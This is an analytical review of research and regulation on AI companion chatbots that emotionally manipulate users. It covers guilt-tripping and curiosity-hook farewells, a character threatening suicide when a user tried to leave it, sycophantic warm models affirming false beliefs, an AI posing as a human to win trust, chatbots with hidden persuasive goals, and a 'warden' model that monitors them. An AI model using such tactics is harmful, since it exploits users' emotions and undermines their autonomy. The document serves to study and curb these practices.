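On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none; it is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the overall figure was "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". Tangermann's *Dark Pattern Trap* gave it as 43 percent, but the counts in the current paper come to 37.4.

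Some of these replies are milder than the word "manipulation" suggests. About a third of them said that the user was leaving too soon, and a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without meaning harm. Without that category, about a quarter of all replies on the five apps would still count as manipulative.

Role-play also makes the audit's results harder to interpret. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a user who chooses a jealous character may want it to try to stop them from leaving. The audit also can't show whether a company instructed its model to reply this way or the model learned to do so in training.

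Apps can retain users through their design as well as through what the companion says. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the screens and menus of five companion apps, including Replika, the only one also in the farewell audit. They found "dark patterns", or designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, in all five. When a user closes a chat on HiWaifu, for example, the app suggests talking to similar characters.

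### How much longer people stay

To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and his colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot based on GPT-4. The software then told each person to choose and send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, assigned at random. People could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

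The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which people only read the exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
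| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect ("I need you!") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one did. The curiosity hook had the largest effect, and "I need you!", the plainest appeal to the companion's own feelings, had the smallest.

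The paper's headline claim is that these tactics increased engagement "by up to 14×". This refers to the curiosity hook, which raised the average number of messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The increase is more than 14 times the starting figure, so people sent nearly 16 times as many messages. The multiple is large mainly because the starting figure is so small. An average of 0.23 means that at least three-quarters of the people who got a neutral goodbye wrote nothing more. With "I need you!", people sent about four times as many messages as after a neutral goodbye, but that was less than one extra message each on average.

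The comparison also favours the manipulative replies. "Goodbye and take care" ends the conversation, whereas a person who wants to hear Jessie's "one more thing" has to write back. A friendly question without pressure, such as asking what the user is doing tomorrow, might also have kept people talking. The experiment didn't include such a reply, so it can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from the effect of leaving the conversation open.

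Afterwards, people rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers checked whether each reply raised a feeling, and whether people who felt it more strongly also stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer. This fits short bursts of protest, a form of reactance, from people who felt that Jessie was interfering with their freedom to leave. Guilt and expected enjoyment explained none of the effects. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, so some may have inferred from having stayed that they had been curious.

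Companion apps may also rely on curiosity at other times. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that Replika expressed curiosity more often than any other emotion in conversations with simulated users, and that this seemed to draw out longer answers.

Much of the extra writing to Jessie came from people who still meant to leave. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which the person wrote at least once more after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4 percent the person said again that they were leaving. About 43 percent answered politely, 31 percent continued out of curiosity and 15 percent objected, with some conversations in more than one group. Everyone in the curiosity-hook group showed curiosity. Hardly anyone who had read "I need you!" did, and more than half of that group answered politely. One participant told Jessie she had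 been "more than enough", and another wrote, "you're going to stop existing lol". After the needier replies, a good part of the measured engagement seems to have come from people trying to leave without being rude.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, a hook worked about equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. It raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged. But 15 minutes is too short to build much of a relationship, and withholding information can make even a stranger curious. A long relationship ought to matter more for a reply like "I need you!", which this experiment didn't include.

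### Is an extra minute a harm?

People stayed 82 seconds longer after the curiosity hook than after a neutral goodbye, and 26 seconds longer after "I need you!" This is trivial on any one evening, and friends delay each other at the door for much longer. If a user said goodbye every night and the effect never wore off, the delays would add up to about eight hours a year for the hook and less than three for the plea. The real loss could be smaller if people learn to ignore these replies, or larger if one more message often leads to another half hour of conversation.

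The extra minutes a user stays may be the wrong measure of harm, however, since a manipulative plea to stay involves process harm even when the user leaves at once. The curiosity hook is harder to judge because people chose to hear more. Much depends on whether the chatbot had anything worth adding, because if it didn't, the hook was a small deception.

An extra minute with a companion does little harm to someone taking part in a paid study, but it may do more to someone who needs to sleep or is trying to stop using the companion altogether.

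Companies might stop using these tactics on their own if users punished them for it. In the experiment on quitting, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app. Their wish to quit was much higher after the restraint or the "I need you!" message than after a neutral goodbye, but no higher after the curiosity hook. People recognised the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply but didn't seem to mind it much.

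A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove its most effective tactic. Participants reported their intentions about an app they had not used, so the results may overstate or understate how many attached users would really leave. According to an April 2026 summary of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, people were less likely to continue out of curiosity when they perceived an intent to manipulate, so learning to recognise the tactic may offer some protection.

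### Longer relationships

Evidence about people with real companions is less controlled, but it suggests that guilt matters more than it did with Jessie. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot, some for more than a year. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats.

One woman said her companion asked her over and over whether she really loved him, and didn't believe her when she swore she did. A man mentioned to his companion that he was tired of studying, and she replied that this had made her wonder whether he would stop talking to her once his life got better. He dropped the subject and asked what was worrying her. In both cases the user ended up comforting the chatbot, as we would expect from De Freitas's account of caregiving. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that they felt obliged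 to look after their companions.

Quitting a companion permanently could be harder than ending a conversation for the night. One participant had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another wanted to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened even though she knew it wasn't a real person, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship. A user of the site had based the character on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come partly from that role.

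The researchers who studied farewells had expected guilt to have little effect in their experiment, because people usually feel it towards someone they are already close to. The interviews support that explanation, but they aren't evidence of how common such guilt is. Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people who had posted publicly about their companions, so participants probably had more dramatic stories than most users. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) also describes users whose chatbots made them feel guilty about leaving or deleting their accounts, but only 11 of the user reports it analysed described emotional manipulation of this general kind.

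*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real chats. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, this predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. When the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was over 50 percent longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who would have talked for a long time anyway may be more likely to bring up love and consciousness.

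De Freitas proposes a better test, in which researchers could strengthen some users' attachment, for instance through repeated conversations or a more personalised companion, and then see whether pleas to stay work better on them. If they do, as he expects, the 26 extra seconds that strangers stayed after "I need you!" underestimate the plea's effect on the people most likely to receive it.

### A week of texting

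A companion may gain more influence through steady attention than by pleading. Because some criminals befriend people online for weeks before defrauding them, *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI agent could win the kind of trust that such criminals exploit.

Participants agreed to text each of two strangers for at least 15 minutes a day for a week, in a study of how people form relationships online. They believed both strangers were human, but one was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a similar plan for building a platonic friendship, and on the seventh day each asked the participant to install a harmless app. Thirty-two people began the study and 22 finished it.

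The AI scored higher than the human on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance), particularly on emotional trust and felt connection. There was no clear difference in reliability or trust in online communication. Of the 22 participants, 10 (46 percent) installed the app that the AI suggested and 4 (18 percent) installed the one that the human suggested.

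The AI seems to have won because participants enjoyed its company, which is a different kind of emotional influence from a plea like "I need you!" Participants sent it 70 to 80 percent of all their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said talking to it was "almost addictive".

The comparison favors the AI in some ways. The human partners lacked the experience and desperation of people who do this work for criminals. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may have found the AI's app more useful. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Because participants thought they were texting people, the study doesn't show that people would trust a companion as much if they knew it was an AI. Some participants briefly wondered during the week whether a partner was artificial, but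 hardly any concluded that it was. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which.

The result is better evidence that an AI can match an ordinary person at building trust by text than that it reliably does better. Even matching a person matters, because a company or a criminal can run thousands of copies of an agent.

### Warm models and false beliefs

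Someone who trusts a companion will probably take its word on other subjects, so it matters whether a warm companion is accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how training for warmth affects accuracy in five LLMs, including GPT-4o. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, had the chatbots' answers rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained the models further on the results. Then they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

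The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four kinds of question, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's summary speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions were between 4.9 and 8.6. The gap grew in some conditions:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
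| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user writes that they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

The researchers checked whether warmth was responsible for the errors. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so the training hadn't made them generally less capable. Their answers were shorter, but this explained little of the gap in accuracy. The strongest evidence came from training three of the models on "cold" versions of the same answers, which were direct and unemotional. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so the training itself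 doesn't seem to have caused the errors, though warm and cold answers may have differed in other ways, such as how much they hedged.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the connection between warmth and inaccuracy from people, who often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. If so, developers might be able to break it with training examples that are both kind and correct. But the team tried to keep the content the same when rewriting its training examples to be warmer, and accuracy still fell. Instructing a model to be warm may reduce accuracy less than training it to be. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the team's paper, reports that instructions produced a smaller and less consistent drop.

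These models date from 2024, and the tests used single questions with known answers. The study didn't measure whether anyone believed the wrong answers. It nevertheless identifies a kind of emotional influence that involves no appeal. A companion that agrees with a sad user can make a false belief harder to give up, even though it isn't trying to change the user's mind.

Real users describe something similar. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants told her companion that she tended to give up when things got hard. It answered that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she came to trust its judgement more and ask for it more often. Another went to her companion to hear that she was right and her boyfriend was wrong. Neither conversation involved a question with a checkable answer, so a benchmark like the one Ibrahim and colleagues used wouldn't detect the problem.

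### Loneliness and comfort

Companions also help some people, at least for a while. In experiments that De Freitas reviews, talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. Feeling heard seemed to be the main reason. The relief continued through a week of daily use but didn't build from session to session.

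The evidence for other benefits is weaker. De Freitas cites a survey in which 3 percent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. This would matter enormously if it were even partly right, but it relies on users' own judgement of what would have happened without the app. In another study, a wellness companion improved students' well-being over six weeks compared with students who didn't have one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists other possible benefits, including help for people whose disabilities make ordinary social life difficult.

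A longer experiment was less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial its researchers ran with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

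De Freitas objects that the students with human partners had briefly met them in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are reasonable objections to comparing humans with chatbots, but the brief meeting can't explain why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal entry. The two sets of findings are compatible if a companion relieves loneliness during and just after a conversation without making someone less lonely in general. A fellow student can also introduce you to other people.

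A longer-term worry is that companions replace human company. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensely or more for companionship at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The indirect links were small. Chatbot use one standard deviation above average at the start was linked, through continued use, to well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later.

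Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. People who already spend little time with others may turn to a chatbot for company. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't answer the second survey, and they may have included those who had been helped or harmed the most.

An experiment on giving up AI provides evidence about cause and effect, though it involved general assistants rather than companions. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026) reports that people who went without these assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than a control group. The difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most had used it mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked other people for help during the break instead.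 If assistants used mainly for productivity can displace a little human contact, a companion that complains when its user goes out could displace more, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

A companion seems able to provide these benefits without objecting when its user leaves. In the loneliness experiments, people benefited from feeling heard, and in the farewell experiments, manipulative replies kept people talking without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

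## What limits do laws, company rules and safeguards set?

Users would probably lose little if companion chatbots were forbidden to plead with them to stay, since the chatbots can comfort people without doing so. Few laws include such a rule. The European Union bans AI manipulation only when it is likely to cause significant harm, and the companion chatbot laws of New York and California mostly require notices and precautions against suicide. China's rules, in force since July 2026, deal more directly with chatbots that keep talking after a user tries to leave.

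### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices for any AI system, including shopping assistants and general chatbots. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give its interpretation of the bans but aren't legally binding.

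Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets four conditions together:

1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that the person decides something they otherwise would not have.
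4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the other two kinds to amendments by the European Parliament. Without those amendments, the ban would hardly have covered emotional appeals, because people generally notice them.

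If a companion chatbot answers "goodnight" with "I need you!", it easily meets the ban's first condition and probably meets the second. The European Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if it is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Despite the word "purposefully", nobody has to intend this. The ban can still apply if the model learned guilt trips from its training data or because they earned good feedback, so an investigator wouldn't have to find out whether the company wrote the plea. The company has a defence if the behaviour was merely incidental and it had taken suitable precautions. It can't argue that the plea was obvious, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

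The third condition is harder to meet. In the farewell experiment, this plea delayed people by only 26 seconds on average, and many of those who replied seem to have understood that they could leave. Authorities would normally ask how the average member of the targeted group would react, so it is difficult to argue that such a plea impairs anyone's decision. But the European Commission also allows them to consider particular individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised. That might help a user whose companion has learned over a year what makes her feel guilty.

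The case is most likely to fail on the fourth condition, significant harm. The Commission considers how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Brief and reversible effects can count if they happen often, but the effect on each individual must still be material and significant. If a million users each lost 26 seconds in one evening, they would lose about 7,200 hours in total, but none of them would have suffered significant harm. This test leaves out the cumulative harm to society that worries Akbulut and colleagues.

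The European Commission gives examples of two companion apps, one that would be banned and one that wouldn't. The first uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. The second is human-like and engaging, but isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A guilt-inducing goodbye could appear in either app. To ban it, an authority would need evidence that the app is likely to harm its users, though not that it already has. That means evidence about the app's effects over months, and the available surveys mostly show small correlations. The character who threatened to kill itself when a user tried to break up with it would be a much stronger case for a ban than one who says "I need you!"

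### Vulnerable users and lawful appeals

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It again requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people in these groups may already be less able to make such a decision.

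Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban, unless the app also exploited, for example, a long-term mental impairment. Children are better protected. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotions, encourages unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission adds that a risk acceptable for adults may be unacceptable for children, so the same goodbye could be lawful in an app for adults but unlawful in one for twelve-year-olds.

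The ban doesn't cover most emotional persuasion. The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as appealing to "reason and emotions" while being open about the system's aims and giving accurate, relevant information. Under this standard, a charity's chatbot could truthfully describe injured children. The ban also allows ordinary advertising unless it uses the banned techniques in a harmful way.

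Some dishonest appeals also fall outside the Act's prohibition. The health chatbot that exaggerates a patient's risk of stroke uses a deceptive technique and changes her decision, but the medicine helps her, so the fourth condition is not met. The Commission reaches a similar conclusion about a chatbot that secretly uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Because the Act mainly regulates harmful outcomes, it is a poor guide to whether an appeal wrongs someone.

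Consumer law may cover some of what the Act misses. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead consumers into transactions they would not otherwise have made, and it does not require significant harm. The directive seems to apply more naturally than Article 5 to a companion chatbot that pleads with someone not to cancel a subscription.

Companies that break the Article 5 bans risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Companies may study manipulative techniques in research and development before releasing a product, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying out different guilt trips on actual customers.

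The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments dated 8 July, adds sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material to the banned practices. Its explanation of the changes to Article 5 doesn't mention emotional manipulation. The amendments also affect who would investigate, because the EU's AI Office will supervise most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. National authorities will usually still supervise companion apps that use another company's model.

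### Reading emotions from faces and voices

The Act has separate rules for emotion recognition systems, which it defines as systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of moving. The European Commission excludes systems that infer emotions only from the content of written text, but includes those that infer them from how a person types, such as the rhythm of their keystrokes.

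Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, including its use on job applicants, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. *PRISMA*'s negotiator estimates a job candidate's emotions before making a counteroffer. It would fall outside the ban if it used only the candidate's written words, but an employer in the EU could not use it if it listened for confidence in the candidate's voice, even though the candidate might find both versions equally intrusive.

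Shops have more freedom to use emotion recognition. AffectMind, the sales system that analyses customers' faces and voices, is not banned merely because it recognises emotions. The Act classes such systems as high-risk, but the European Parliament and Council postponed the further duties this brings from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the rules on telling people about emotion recognition. The ban on harmful manipulation could also apply. The European Commission gives an example of manipulation uncomfortably close to AffectMind, in which a system secretly infers customers' emotions to offer them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A ban would still depend on significant harm.

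### The code for general-purpose models

The model behind a small companion app can also serve millions of people through other products. The Act places extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers one way to meet these duties in its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

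According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The companies estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is.

The code is concerned with large-scale manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of whole populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that writes clingy messages when users say goodbye might therefore not matter under the code, even if it does so every night, though one that could manipulate thousands of voters or officials clearly would. Still, the code makes developers look for manipulation before release, whereas an authority enforcing Article 5 will often have to start from a product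 that people already use.

### Companion laws in the United States and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship. Their operators must tell users that they are not talking with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

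California's Senate Bill 243 has applied since January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to take precautions against conversations that encourage suicide. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Neither state's law bans guilt trips or emotional dependence as such, so an app could disclose that it is artificial and still tell a user that it will be lonely without her.

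House Bill 2225, from Washington state's 2026 legislative session, addresses the farewell problem more directly. It lists manipulative techniques that operators should not use with minors, including simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation. Because the provision describes the conduct itself, nobody would have to show that a particular goodbye had harmed a child. The provision would not give adults the same protection.

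China's Interim Measures cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes them article by article in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

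Article 8 bans providers from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate rights and interests. It also bans catering to users excessively, making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their real relationships. The ban on excessive catering could apply to the warm models' agreement with sad users' false beliefs, which no rule about guilt or fear would cover. Another article forbids providers from designing services to replace real social interaction or control users' psychology.

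The rule on leaving is more concrete. Providers must offer a convenient way out, such as a button or keyword, stop the service promptly when the user asks, and not obstruct the user's exit by continuing the interaction. If typing "goodnight" counts as asking to leave, the rule seems to cover both "I need you!" and the curiosity hook, which kept people in the conversation longest even though it bothered them least. Unlike Article 5 of the EU's Act, the exit rule doesn't require proof of harm. It may also cover a playful "You're leaving already?" from a character the user chose for its jealousy, although a regulator would have little reason to pursue that.

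| Rules in force | Do they name emotional manipulation? | Do they name emotional dependence? | Do they restrict pleas to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, but not emotion specifically | Only the guidelines do, as a possible harm | Only if the four conditions are met |
| New York | No | No | No |
| California | No | No | No |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the user asks to leave |

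China's rules exclude customer service, work assistants, educational services and question answering, so they would probably not apply to AffectMind or a fundraising chatbot. Latham & Watkins also thinks the rules are unlikely to cover providers based abroad. Fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for refusing to correct a problem or for serious cases, and go up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. A large company could easily afford these fines, but an order to stop the service would hurt it far more.

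In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for defining terms loosely and classifying vulnerable people too simply. The Measures give special protection to elderly users and to minors, who are not allowed to have virtual partners or relatives. Dong and Wang want the Measures to consider users' mental state as well. That would help troubled adults whom the EU's list of vulnerabilities may also miss, but providers would have to assess users' mental health, which many people would not want a companion app to do.

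The American and Chinese approaches reflect different views about who should decide what makes a good relationship with a chatbot. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares a draft of the Measures with the New York and California laws. On Xin's reading, the American laws leave the relationship to the user's own choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while China's draft treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. China's approach offers more protection from a manipulative companion, but it also gives officials more say over private conversations. Article 8, which bans emotional manipulation, also bans content that violates "socialist core values".

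### What companies ask of their own models

Developers can go further than the law by training models to avoid certain appeals. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. It allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is "accurate and relevant". It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

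This is close to asking whether an emotion fits its object. The charity's true report passes, but the exaggerated stroke risk fails, and so does "I need you!" unless the chatbot really has needs and they are a good reason for the user to stay up. The test can miss emotion that is out of proportion, because a true and relevant fact can still frighten someone more than it should. For example, a model could accurately recite every symptom of a stroke to a patient with a 2 percent risk.

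OpenAI's Model Spec, which likewise describes how the company wants its models to behave, focuses on the model's aims. Under the 2025 versions, the model must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, for example through "psychological manipulation", and it should not build a relationship that undermines a user's interest in real-world connections. The relationship rule suits companion chatbots well, because it would cover one that made someone dependent through patient listening without ever pleading. It is less help in judging a single sentence. To decide whether a frightening health warning is steering, a developer has to judge what the model is trying to achieve.

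Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind used results from the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in its report on Gemini 3 Pro under this framework, and judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

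Google DeepMind's framework measures how much damage a model could do, while Anthropic's rule applies to each appeal the model makes. A model could therefore be safe under the framework and break the rule in every conversation. The reverse is also possible, because a model that uses only accurate and relevant facts could be extraordinarily persuasive and, if misused, might be more dangerous than one that begs people not to log off.

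None of these documents guarantees that a model will behave as its developer wants. When Yue and colleagues told one model to respect users' autonomy, its scores fell for some kinds of manipulation but rose for others. A companion company can also build its product on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, and train it to act as needy as the company wants.

### A second model that warns the user

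*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard that could help in such cases because it doesn't depend on the persuader's good behaviour. The "warden" is a second LLM that follows the conversation and, after each chatbot message, either stays silent or privately warns the user. The warden can't see the chatbot's hidden reasoning or block its messages, and the user can ignore the advice.

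In the experiment, 120 people each made decisions in four scenarios with a chatbot's help. They chose between job candidates, decided how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, picked a business strategy for a board meeting, and invested in one of three simulated funds. In two of the four scenarios, chosen at random, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate, and in the other two it was just trying to help. Some participants had a warden in all four scenarios and the others had none. The chatbot was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

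The chatbot achieved its hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden worked best in the investment scenario, where it lowered the chatbot's success rate by 45 percentage points, and worst in the hiring scenario, where the 19-point drop was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advice. When the chatbot was trying to help, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often misclassified a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. Not all of this was a real loss, because people who refused full access in the file scenario often offered to share only the files the assistant needed, which seems sensible.

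Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often the chatbots it monitors are manipulative. It prevented about 35 bad choices per 100 conversations with a manipulative chatbot, but it also prevented about 8.6 good choices per 100 conversations with an honest one. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious and p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, the warden does more good than harm when 35p > 8.6(1 − p), or when p is above about 20 percent. If falling for manipulation is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the break-even point drops to about 2.4 percent. So a warden makes sense for a sales chatbot that earns a commission, but running one during every conversation with an ordinary assistant could easily make people's decisions worse.

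Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in 14 scenarios, with LLMs in place of users. Wardens cut the manipulative chatbots' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 percent and the honest chatbots' rate by 14.8 points. The warden's capability made surprisingly little difference. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the manipulators' success rate to 13.5 percent, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8 percent. This is encouraging, since users may have to rely on a cheap model to watch an expensive one. But no single LLM predicted human decisions well in the four scenarios that were also tested with people, so the exact figures may not apply to real users.

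The human experiment also can't show why people listened to the warden. Its advice may have been useful, or its presence may have put them on guard. None of the four scenarios relied on guilt, loneliness or affection. Participants had never used the chatbot before and had no reason to mind when the warden criticised it. Someone who loves her companion chatbot might resent a warden that called it manipulative, and switch the warden off.

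The warden's effect on legitimate emotional appeals is also untested. The false alarms in hiring suggest that a warden could flag a truthful description of a stroke, or a charity's account of injured children, as an attempt to frighten or shame the user. A better warden would check whether the claim was true and relevant before objecting. A warden also reduces privacy, because a second model has to read everything. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running it on the user's own device, which would be especially important for conversations with an AI companion.

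### Notices, goodbyes and training

Telling people they are talking with an AI is the most common legal requirement and among the cheapest to meet. It works best against deception about identity. A notice would have told participants in the week-long texting study that one of their partners was an AI, and it would have made it harder for fundraising chatbots to claim they were donating their own money. A notice still allows emotional appeals, such as a charity's descriptions of the children it helps.

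Users of companion apps usually know that they are talking with an AI. The woman whose AI character threatened suicide knew this and was still frightened. The European Commission treats labels as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but accepts that a labelled chatbot may still distort people's behaviour.

The evidence for disclosing the chatbot's goal is discouraging so far, although such disclosure sounds more useful because a hidden goal caused much of the harm in experiments on bad advice. Disclosing the bank's interest made no clear difference to the investors studied by Greubel and colleagues, and chatbots changed some voters' minds in the election experiments despite a warning. A vague statement of interest may be too easy to ignore. A specific one shown next to the recommendation, such as "I earn more if you choose fund B", might work better, but it needs testing. So does a companion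 chatbot that tells users, when they say goodbye, that its maker profits from longer conversations.

Neutral goodbyes have better support, because people in the farewell experiment left sooner after one than after any of the manipulative replies. The audit found no manipulative replies from Flourish, which suggests that a commercial product can do without them. A developer could use a small program to recognise when a user is leaving and limit the companion to a short, friendly reply. This would reduce engagement somewhat and make role-play less dramatic, though users could perhaps choose to switch the drama back on.

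Such a rule needs an exception for emergencies. A user who writes "goodbye forever" may be in danger, and a cheerful farewell would be the wrong response. Latham & Watkins report that China's Measures require providers both to let people leave and to step in when they detect a threat to someone's life. A health chatbot may also have good reason to delay a patient briefly, for example to remind her that she hasn't taken her evening dose. The rule should therefore stop the chatbot from using its supposed feelings or an empty teaser to keep someone talking, but allow it to mention something the user needs to know.

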